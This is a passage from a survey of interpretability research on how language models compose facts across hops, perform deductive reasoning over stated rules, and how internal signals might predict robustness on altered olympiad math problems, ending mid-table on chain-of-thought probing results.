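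*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) addressed this gap with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that token immediately or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

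The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant":

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the original activation, and the two columns of V are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The vector c contains the activation's coordinates along those directions, and σ swaps them. For example, coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" become 1 and 5. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

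They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These directions came from general text, unlike those that distributed alignment search finds, so the success rate is not a result of fitting.

The "spider" direction could still contain a trace of the answer 8. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If swapping the intermediate entities worked only because it also swapped the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

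In another check, on 90 prompts, the researchers represented each intermediate entity by an average over prompts that imply it but ask different questions about it. These prompts don't all share an answer, so the average should contain little of any answer. The researchers split the average into a small part, made up of a few Jacobian lens directions that explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part produced the predicted answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they also held the entity's lens coordinates at their original values.

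This is good evidence that the models often use the intermediate entity. When a swap failed, the model may have recalled the answer directly, or the swap may have missed part of the representation, since the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

The same method has been applied to arithmetic with two intermediate steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly evaluated (4+17)×2+7 as 49. The lens showed 21 as the top token about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. In patching experiments, the activations mattered at the same depths. This suggests that the model adds first and then multiplies, though the evidence would be stronger if a search for 8 and 34, the products it would get by multiplying first, found neither.

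### Known facts that do not combine

Models often fail two-hop questions even when they can recall both facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions. The model could recall both facts for 1,029 of the two-hop questions but answered only 609 of these (59%) correctly.

*Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues, offers one explanation for why models get these questions wrong. If a model finds the intermediate entity in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look up the second fact. According to Liu and colleagues, copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones improved the answers. The copying gives the model another chance to use layers it had already passed.

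Also in 2024, Wang and colleagues studied small transformers trained only on invented facts. The networks learned to combine facts long after they had memorised their training examples, as in grokking, but they failed to combine facts that they had never seen in a combination during training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same design to find out why. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 facts, for a total of 40,000. An eight-layer transformer learned every fact individually. It also learned 273,600 two-hop combinations, but these used only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The network saw the remaining 5% (the isolated facts) only on their own.

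The network eventually answered new combinations of two practised facts perfectly. Later in training, it also improved on questions with an isolated first fact and a practised second one. But whenever the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance. In the example, the network could use an isolated "Dallas is in Texas" but not an isolated "the capital of Texas is Austin".

To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues first located the intermediate entity. With the logit lens, they could see it clearly by layer 5, at the token for the first relation ("is in the state"). They then tested whether the network represents an entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. In the example, this means replacing the "Texas" retrieved for Dallas with the "Texas" retrieved for Houston. Early in training, such replacements usually made the answer wrong. Later the network still answered correctly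 after a replacement, at first only when it came from a practised fact. Replacements from isolated facts began to work at about the time the network learned to use isolated facts as the first step.

The network therefore retrieves the intermediate entity correctly in both cases, so the problem must lie in the second step. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between layers. When the question is just "Texas, capital", the lower layers look up Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn this into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers have to look up its capital, which they never learned to do from training on single facts. They can do it for practised facts only because the two-hop training examples required it.

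A linear formula could predict the final activation from the layer 5 activation almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. This fits the idea that the upper layers do little processing for single facts. However, every two-hop question has to bring in information from another token after layer 5, so the result can't explain why the model answers some of them correctly and others incorrectly.

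A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They continued training only the upper layers, using isolated facts presented as activations instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on questions with an isolated second fact, although the extra training contained no two-hop questions. The mismatch explanation predicts this result, because the upper layers had now learned to look up those facts from an intermediate representation.

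*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar failure with questions about a set of 100,000 people, such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For people left out of the two-hop training, the model could identify the friend and recall the friend's birthday, but it almost always failed to combine the two facts.

### Running the same layers twice

If the second fact is stored in layers that have already run, one remedy is to run those layers again. Zhang and colleagues built a looped network in which the top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four. Any fact the network can look up in the first pass should then also be available in the second.

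| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network | Looped, Llama-style | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 83% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 54% | 66% |

The last column uses questions in ordinary language, which Zhang and colleagues built from Wikidata.

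Looping also changed how the network represents the intermediate entity. In the looped network, the layer 5 activation that represented the entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the layer 1 activation produced when the network reads the entity's own token, compared with about zero in the ordinary network. The lower layers learned to look up facts from tokens, so they can use an intermediate entity that is represented like a token.

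The mismatch does not explain all the errors. If isolated first and second facts caused errors independently, the Llama-style network should answer about 82% of questions with two isolated facts correctly (99% × 83%), but it answered only 54% correctly. The other looped networks also scored below this estimate. Perhaps intermediate entities from isolated facts are a slightly worse match for the second pass.

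Other experiments support that interpretation. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that probes could read the intermediate entity almost perfectly after the first loop of a looped transformer, even though the activation was poorly aligned with the entity's token embedding. Realigning the activation, without further training, nearly closed the accuracy gap on new combinations. The entity was present in these networks, but in a form that the next step couldn't use well. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers learn to combine isolated facts and attributes this to their shared weights.

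Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would extend the technique until humans could no longer follow the models' reasoning steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra, answering without written reasoning, did much better than earlier models on tasks that require successive steps, including chained look-ups. Looping is a plausible reason, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of Astra's other differences.

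### New facts in existing models

General language models combine many of their facts, so the mismatch in Zhang and colleagues' networks can't completely prevent them from doing so. The mismatch becomes much more visible when a model is taught something new. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. The models repeated the new fact correctly at least 97% of the time. But they were right only about 30% of the time on questions that needed it as an intermediate step, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. With the original facts, they had answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly.

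These questions are a particularly clean test of composition because the model can't have memorised the pairing of the person with the head of state of their country. That connection didn't exist before the edit, so it wasn't in the training data.

To find out when a model needs the intermediate entity, Shi recorded the model's activation for a country in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Shi then wrote this activation into the last token of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the activation helped at layers 2 to 10 of 28. Across the models tested, it raised accuracy from at most 6% to between 20% and 26%, compared with 22% to 34% when the question named the country. Inserting it in a late layer didn't help, which fits the idea that models can find the intermediate entity too late to use it.

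Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to output the new country's name but did not put the new country where later layers could use it. At layer 24 of the edited Qwen model, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers after fine-tuning were the new country's name, such as "Japan" in reply to a question about a head of state.

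Shi confirmed this by replacing the activation in the edited models with the one from the neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Shi also added a term to the training objective to pull the activation towards the one from the neutral sentence. The three models then answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, more than they had with their original facts.

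Two-hop failures can therefore have opposite causes. Zhang and colleagues' networks found the right intermediate entity but couldn't look up the next fact from it. In Shi's models, the second lookup worked but did not receive the right entity. Both failures produce the same wrong answers, and only an intervention at the intermediate step can distinguish them.

### When the answer appears first

If a model composes facts one after another, the intermediate entity should become readable before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions that GPT-J and Llama 3-8B answered correctly. They copied activations into a separate prompt that makes the model describe their content, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared. For two-hop questions, the intermediate entity did appear before the answer. In Llama 3-8B, it first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the last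 token of the subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question.

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity, which appeared at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. Their interventions suggest that this early recall influences the final answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions.

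The order in which entities become readable is weak evidence of whether the model uses the intermediate entity to reach the answer. An answer that is readable early may be only one of several candidates that the model associates with the question, and the model may still need the intermediate entity to choose between them. A readable intermediate entity may also be a by-product that the model doesn't use, like the powers and quotients in Darade and Thorat's networks.

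A convincing demonstration of composition should meet three conditions. The model can't have memorised the answer to the question, swapping the intermediate entity changes the answer as predicted, and the replacement entity comes from a prompt that doesn't contain the new answer. Shi's experiments meet all three, but in fine-tuned models. Anthropic's swaps used unmodified models and controlled for replacements that carry the new answer with them, but they used familiar facts, for which a model can have a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

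For familiar facts, researchers also need to remove the intermediate entity and check whether the model still answers correctly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact. If Claude still answered "Austin" after researchers removed every representation of Texas, the shortcut would be enough to produce the answer by itself, even though replacing Texas with California can change the answer to Sacramento.

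## Deduction from stated rules

A language model may associate Dallas with Austin so strongly that it doesn't need Texas to get from one to the other. Logic puzzles about arbitrary letters rule out this kind of shortcut, because the prompt states every premise and the letters mean something different each time. For example:

*If A or B, then C. If D, then E. A is true, B is false and D is true. Is C true?*

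A solver has to find the rule that leads to C, look up whether A and B are true, and apply the "or". C is true because A is. The rule about D is a distraction. If the rule for C required both A and B, the same facts would not prove it.

### Four groups of attention heads

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) tested three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, on problems like this. The models had to write a short proof starting with the premise that settles the question, here A. They succeeded on 70% to 86% of the problems. When a proof of an "or" problem was wrong, its first letter was wrong, so the researchers studied how the models choose that letter.

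Each layer has several attention heads, and each head selects which tokens to copy information from. To find the important heads, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D, and patched one head at a time. They found 13 important heads in Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Where a typical head attends | Score without this group |
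|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Over 85% on the conclusion of the relevant rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | About 50% on the letter in the question | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | About 60% on the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | About 80% on the premise to write down | −1.11 |

The scores come from a test in which only the chosen heads ran normally, while all other heads kept their activations from the prompt about E. A score of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers D to A by the same amount. All 13 heads together scored 0.94.

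This test mainly measures whether the model finds the right rule. A circuit that found the rule but couldn't tell A from B would also move the model from D towards A. Heads outside the 13 may also contribute information about the facts, since both prompts state the same facts. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values and found that the fact-processing heads had the strongest effect, so those heads do respond to what is true.

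Whether the two smaller models apply the "or" is less clear, because the researchers gave them only "or" problems, where picking whichever premise is true always works. They tested Gemma-2-27B on both connectives, and some of its heads attended to the words "and" and "or". Those heads strongly affected the answer when the researchers changed one word to the other. This is better evidence that a model uses the connective, although it doesn't show how the model combines it with the facts.

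The pretrained models did little of this work until they reached the question. By contrast, a probe could read a partial answer from the second layer of three-layer transformers that the researchers trained on the same task.

### Stages across four models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that holds across models and types of formula. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". The model has to answer True or False immediately. The 20,000 prompts cover 11 types of formula, and about half of them need an extra step, in which one formula defines a new variable and another uses it. Every prompt has a partner with the opposite answer, usually because the facts differ. Each prompt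 also has a version that puts the formula before the facts.

The study is about evaluating formulas, although its 11 types are named after laws of logic. The example belongs to De Morgan's laws, which make "not A or not B" equivalent to "not (A and B)". A model can get the answer by substituting the truth values into the formula as written, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows the law.

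In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of one layer at a time, at the tokens of the facts, the formula or the question, with the average over the whole prompt. They measured how much this reduced the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the wrong one. Replacing the facts reduced this difference most in early layers, replacing the formula in middle layers, and replacing the question in late layers. The order was the same in all four models. It also stayed the same when the formula was put first, so it doesn't simply follow word order.

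The architecture could explain much of this order, because any method of solving the task has to move the relevant information to the end of the prompt by the last layers. A model that had memorised which answers go with which patterns of facts and formulas might show the same stages.

The researchers then patched single tokens between partner prompts. When the facts came first, the information distinguishing the two prompts was mainly at the truth value in early layers, at the last token of the formula in middle layers, and at the last token of the question in late layers. The original truth values still had some influence in the late layers, and this influence was greater for the types of formula that were harder for a model, with an average correlation of 0.45 across the four models and two prompt orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that models go back to the facts when they can't compress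 a problem into a single forward path.

Finally, they ranked the attention heads by how much damage removing them caused, and sorted the most important ones by where they attend. "Splitting" heads attend to commas, "transmission" heads gather information within a clause, and "fact-retrieval" heads attend to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-8B, 370 heads received one of these labels, about a third of the model's total.

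Removing 64 fact-retrieval heads from Qwen3-14B reduced the difference in probability by 0.74. The reduction was 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads, while removing 64 unlabelled heads increased the difference by 0.04. This comparison provides little evidence that the labels are accurate, because only heads already found to be important were labelled. A better test would check for a specific error. For example, removing the fact-retrieval heads that attend to B might make the model answer as if B's value were missing, while still using A's value correctly.

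The evidence for separate roles was much weaker in the other two models:

| Model, facts first | Right answers | Right on both partners | Effect of removing labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | Far more damage than removing other heads |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | Far more damage than removing other heads |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | Accuracy falls to about the same level for every role |
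| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | Severe damage, but removing other heads also does damage |

Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs in which a model answered both prompts correctly. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, so the Llama and Mistral samples probably include many lucky guesses.

The restriction also leaves out some informative failures. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved every De Morgan problem but only 54% of the problems built on a contradiction such as "A and not A", which is false whatever A is. If the model applied general rules for "not" and "and", its accuracy should not be so much lower on the contradiction problems.

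Neither study explains where a model applies the connective. Hong and colleagues found that the MLPs mattered little for their task. Chen and colleagues found layers where the MLPs mattered, but did not work out what those MLPs compute.

### When the model writes out its steps

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied five models that write down each inference before they answer. The models were least certain at three points: when they chose a premise, when they decided whether to add another, and when they chose a rule. For each of these decisions, the researchers took the activations of the 30 most important attention heads, about 3% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, and patched them into a run on an altered prompt. This restored nearly all of the models' original preference when choosing a premise or rule, and 60% to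 85% of it when deciding whether to stop adding premises.

Removing the heads selected for these three decisions, about 3% of all heads, made nearly every inference wrong on the researchers' own problems, although the models could still produce steps in the right format. On two established logic tests, the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 fell to 35% and 41%, close to guessing. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. However, some of the selected heads read the premises, and in one example the model no longer took in the information in the problem. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due as much to failing to read the problem as to faulty deduction.

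### Chaining backwards through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a more complete account of a smaller network. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to find paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections, then a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. A connection such as 7 → 3 works like the rule "if 7, then 3", so each path is a chain of deductions. The network found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

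Working forwards from the root would involve guessing, because a node can have two children. Each node has only one parent, so there is nothing to guess when working backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 4 → 7 → 3 → 12, and the network is at 4 and has to choose the next node:

1. In layer 1, attention copies the start of each connection to the position of its end, so the entry for 12 also contains 3. It also copies the goal, 12, to the last position of the prompt.
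2. In layer 2, attention at the last position finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies its start, 3.
3. In layer 3, it finds the connection that ends in 3 and copies 7.
4. In layer 4, it finds the connection that ends in 7 and copies 4, which is the current node. The next node on the path is therefore 7.

With L layers, a network can climb at most L−1 levels in this way, which is five here.

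To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree. For layer 3, for example, they chose a tree with the same node two levels above the goal. If later layers relied on anything in the head's output besides that node, the replacement would cause errors. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, which is strong evidence for the account.

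For longer paths, the network runs the same backward search from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at tokens whose own content it doesn't need, such as commas, and combines them at the last position. Replacing these stored results had little or no effect for paths of up to five steps but a significant effect for longer ones.

The last two layers also favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This preference correctly rules out dead ends when the goal, which never has children, is more than one step away. It doesn't help when two of the current node's children both lead further, but this is less common on long paths, because a path of ten steps uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves only five for side branches. In a much larger tree, the same preference would often be no better than a guess.

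A model can also get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, so they generate more text instead of using more layers.

### One adder for numbers and variables

The tree-searching network repeats one operation, whereas *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies how a two-layer transformer combines two different ones, looking up a variable and adding. The transformer adds modulo 59, and each term is either a number or one of 12 variables whose value appears earlier in the prompt. For example, if b is 50 and f is 20, the answer to b+f is 11.

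In the first layer, attention labels each assigned number with its variable and brings the labels b and f to the "=" position. In the second layer, attention at "=" uses those labels to copy the matching numbers. The MLP then adds them with periodic neurons like those in other modular-addition networks.

The same MLP handles sums with and without variables, and its input was almost identical for a sum of variables and the same sum in plain numbers. When the researchers isolated the part of the network that copies two numbers to the MLP and adds them, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The whole network scored 99.4% on pairs of numbers that never appeared in training in any form, and 99.6% when variables appeared in positions they had not occupied in training.

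The lookup took longer to generalize. By training step 5,400 the network could look up most variables, but until about step 14,500 it always failed when b was the second input, a position where b never appeared in training. The network attended more weakly to b than to other variables, so the right number did not reach the MLP. A second training run had similar trouble with another variable. Exoo and colleagues could easily have missed this if they had tested only the arrangements that occurred in training.

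### Correct parts, wrong whole

In *Assign and Add*, the network never has to use the result of one sum in another. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) describes a circuit in a small transformer that has a related limit. The transformer has to infer a rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to new symbols. Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and "A S D" gives "pink red". S evidently swaps the colours, so "B S A" should give "red blue".

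The network solved 98% of new problems by matching positions. In the example, the first colour of the output is pink, which belongs to the third symbol, D. The third symbol of the question is A, and A is red, so the network writes "red". It finds "blue" in the same way. This works for any choice of symbols and colours, but as Tang and colleagues describe it, the circuit has no step that evaluates one expression and passes the result to another.

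In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) tested nested rules in closely related networks. They examined Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 method, which trains a network on many small invented languages. For each language, the network receives 14 examples and must translate new expressions into colours. Willkomm and colleagues' transformer scored 95.2% on new languages, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that had also occurred in training, and only one contained an unfamiliar form.

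For a harder test, they used two rules of familiar forms. Rule f reverses the order of its two inputs, and rule g keeps it. If "dax" is blue and "wif" is red, then "dax f wif" is "red blue" and "dax g wif" is "blue red". The examples in the prompt showed the rules both separately and in combination, and the network reproduced every example correctly. It then received expressions with three rules, and the inner and outer parts of those expressions as separate questions.

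| Rules in the expression | Both parts right | Whole expression right |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f (f takes precedence) | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, f, g (g takes precedence) | 100% | 2.6% |

The network solved every expression that applied f three times, so length was not the obstacle. For f, g, f, it usually gave the correct answer for f, f, f instead.

Changing the form of a rule also caused failures. When Willkomm and colleagues paired familiar components in new ways, the transformer was 95% accurate, about the same as for familiar pairings. When they moved a rule's symbol to an unfamiliar position, added a third input or made a rule ignore one of its inputs, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%. They conclude that the network substitutes new symbols into structures it was trained on rather than working out the rules.

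The tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show what goes wrong inside the network. The inner result may never form, or it may form where the next step can't use it, as happens in some networks that fail on two-hop questions. Patching in the correct inner result could distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to large language models, which have many more layers and far more varied training.

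### When heads amount to a rule

Finding heads with specialised roles is not enough to show that a model follows a rule of inference, because heads that attend to "True" and "False" would be equally useful to a model that had memorised which answers go with which patterns. A rule should work for any subject matter, and the model should be able to use its conclusion as a premise for the next step.

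Results with arbitrary letters may not carry over to ordinary sentences. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) identified a circuit for syllogisms such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They found signs that attention heads carrying knowledge about the world interfere with this circuit, and that the heads' contributions become more complex in larger models. A model could therefore have a general mechanism for syllogisms while its answers still depend partly on how plausible the conclusion is.

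The backward search in Brinkmann and colleagues' network comes closest to a rule, because it treats all nodes alike and each layer starts from the previous layer's result. The limit of five steps doesn't change this, since a rule can be applied correctly for a limited number of steps. The preference for nodes with children is closer to a pattern match, because its success depends on the shape of the training trees. Both mechanisms contribute to the network's 99.7% accuracy, so we can't tell from the score which one produced a given answer.

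Researchers could apply Brinkmann and colleagues' replacement test to pretrained models, for example with the two-step problems of Chen and colleagues. They would replace the activations that carry the intermediate variable with activations from another problem, where the variable has the same truth value but follows from different facts and a different formula. If the model deduces the variable's value and then uses only that value, its answer should stay the same.

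## Olympiad problems: predicting robustness from a model's internals

Most of the models in the earlier sections had to answer immediately. Models that solve olympiad problems write out a long solution, called a chain of thought, before giving their answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for every later one, so a model can write down a partial result and look it up later.

This makes only part of the computation visible. The model still runs all its layers for every token, and attention can pass along partial results that never appear in the text. A full explanation would have to cover the computation behind each token of the solution and all the information passed between tokens. No one has a complete circuit for such a solution. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the field still consists of case studies and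 local analyses that are hard to compare or generalise. They organised a competition with the more modest goal of predicting, from a model's internals, whether it would also solve altered versions of a problem it has solved.

### Predictions from known mechanisms

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar on simpler tasks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they predicted whether a model's answers would be correct in tasks such as manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. They were especially interested in out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to develop the predictor.

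One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes the intermediate quantities of the expected algorithm. For (2+3)×4, a researcher could patch the supposed representation of the sum from this prompt into other prompts, and trust the answer more if the outputs change as they would under the add-first algorithm. Their other method, value probing, reads the values of the intermediate quantities and uses them to predict whether the answer is correct. If the probe reads the sum as 6, for example, the answer is probably wrong.

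Both methods separated correct from incorrect answers well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods that ignore whether a feature causally affects the model's behaviour. A likely reason is that a feature can correlate with correct answers in one set of questions by chance. If short questions happen to be easy in the training data, question length will predict success there and fail elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, also from 2025, Li and colleagues looked for signs of generalization in attention patterns.

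The methods of Huang and colleagues require the researcher to know in advance which quantities matter. This is reasonable for (2+3)×4 but difficult for an olympiad problem, which usually has several valid solutions.

### A triangle with adjustable sides

The competition's problems come mainly from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems that drew more than 4,000 teams in 2026. Mathematicians turn each problem into a symbolic template by replacing its specific numbers with placeholders and adding a short program that computes the answer.

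One published template concerns a triangle ABC. The bisector of angle B meets AC at X, and a circle passes through A, B and X. Y is another point on the circle, as far from C as X is. The line through X and Y crosses BC at E. The solver must express BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m+n. The template accepts any side lengths where CA is longer than BC and BC is more than twice as long as AB.

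The program uses the power of the point C. If a line through C crosses the circle at two points, the product of their distances from C is the same for every such line, and this product is the power of C. The line CA crosses the circle at X and A, so the power is CX·CA. Dividing it by BC gives the distance from C to B′, the other point where the circle meets the line BC. X and Y also lie on a circle centred on C, so every point on the line XY has equal power with respect to both circles. The program uses this to find E.

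Here are the steps for two triangles with BC = 25 and CA = 30:

| Step | AB = 11 | AB = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CX = BC·CA / (BC+AB) | 20.83 | 21.43 |
| Power of C = CX·CA | 625 | 642.86 |
| CB′ = power / BC | 25 | 25.71 |
| CE = (BC·CB′ + CX²) / (BC+CB′) | 21.18 | 21.73 |
| BE = BC − CE | 275/72 | 1625/497 |
| Answer, m+n | 347 | 2122 |

When AB is 11, CB′ equals BC, so B′ and B are the same point and the circle only touches the line there. A solver who assumes this can skip a step and use

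BE = (BC² − CX²) / (2·BC)

This gives 275/72 and the right answer, 347. When AB is 10, the same formula gives 325/98 and the wrong answer, 423. A benchmark with only the first triangle could not distinguish a solver who knows the general method from one who always assumes the circle touches BC.

The template also provides intermediate quantities, such as CX and CB′, that a researcher could look for in the activations, much as Darade and Thorat looked for powers and quotients. But a model that never computes CB′ might have solved the problem just as soundly with coordinates, so the absence of CB′ would be little evidence about robustness.

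### What the competition counts as robust

Štefánik and colleagues describe seven types of alteration, and the list can be extended. Six should leave the answer unchanged: rephrasing the problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, adding irrelevant information, adding typos, and having experts make edits that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. The seventh makes the problem unsolvable, for example by removing a premise.

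They report some large drops in accuracy, including these:

| Alteration | Model | Original problem | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (the triangle problem) | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 60% |
| Typos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% |
| Renaming | Qwen3.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Irrelevant information | Qwen3.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Different setting | Qwen3.5 | 60% | 10% |
| Expert edits | GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 20% |
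| No solution | Qwen3.5 | 100% | 10% |

These are selected examples, each from a single problem, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are. Some of the failures could also occur in a model with a sound method. It can fail to notice that an altered problem has no solution, and typos may cause it to misread the question.

Changing only the numbers exposed the shortcut in the triangle example, but none of the seven types is a change of this kind. A model that had memorised the answer to a published problem could therefore pass all six answer-preserving tests. To reduce this risk, the organisers use problems that have never appeared on the internet for half of the training set and half of the test set.

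A competing system receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, and must output 1 for robust or 0 for not robust. The paper gives two definitions of these labels. In the text, a model is robust if it answers every altered version correctly, but in the formula it gets a 0 only if it fails on most of them. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, is closer to the stricter definition in the text, since it requires a robust model to pass every check.

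If the 60% in the table for GPT-5.2 on the triangle problem is the share of rephrased versions it solved, the model counts as robust under the formula but not under the prose description. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, where the model doesn't solve the original reliably or the alterations have no consistent effect. That should remove most of the disputed labels, but it also makes the task easier than the one a company would face when choosing a model, because real models will often be unclear cases.

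### The data and the first baselines

The plan includes 150 training problems and 30 private test problems. With at least eight models, that makes about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The test cases are not independent, because several models may fail on the same problem for the same reason. A score of 69% would have a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points on 240 independent cases and about ±17 points on 30. The real uncertainty is probably between the two.

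Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model that ranked in the top three in the latest AIMO. They split a sample of the validation data into ten parts and used each part once as the test set.

| Method | What it uses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 50% |
| Probe | Activations at the last token of the problem, at the best layer | 58.4% ± 7.5 |
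| Confidence classifier | Signals of the model's confidence while it writes | 69.2% ± 10.1 |

The paper doesn't specify what the ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations across the ten parts, the average is more certain than they suggest, and even the probe probably does better than guessing. If they are standard errors, the probe's result is compatible with chance. Both accuracies are also the best of several variants, which tends to make them higher than they would be on new data.

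The confidence classifier may lead because confidence reflects how the model solves the problem, or only because it reflects how hard the problem is. Hard problems are plausibly also the ones where a small alteration makes the model fail. With only one model in the test, a classifier could do well by recognising these problems without learning what makes a model robust. The full competition is a better test because it compares several models on the same problem.

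The rules allow systems to use weights, activations, token probabilities and any statistics an outsider could collect, so a winning entry may contain little interpretability. For instance, it could rewrite the problem a few times and check whether the model's answer changes. This would help someone choose between models, but it would not explain why one is brittle. The competition could support claims about mechanisms only if methods that use activations beat purely behavioural methods given the same computation.

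The website set a submission deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop for 11 December.

### When the model works out its answer

The probe in the competition reads the model's activations before the model starts writing its solution. If the model works out most of the solution while writing, the information the probe needs may not exist yet.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied this timing with much simpler problems, such as "A = 1+B, B = 2+3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the models write steps like "B = 2+3, B = 5, A = 1+B, A = 1+5" before giving the answer, 6. All values are single digits, and the models solve nearly all of the problems.

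For every token position, layer and variable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe to read the variable's value. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not simply memorise that 2+3 is 5. They then recorded the first position at which any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. The table shows the best accuracy before and during the written steps for Qwen2.5-7B:

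| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | Before writing | While writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1+B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
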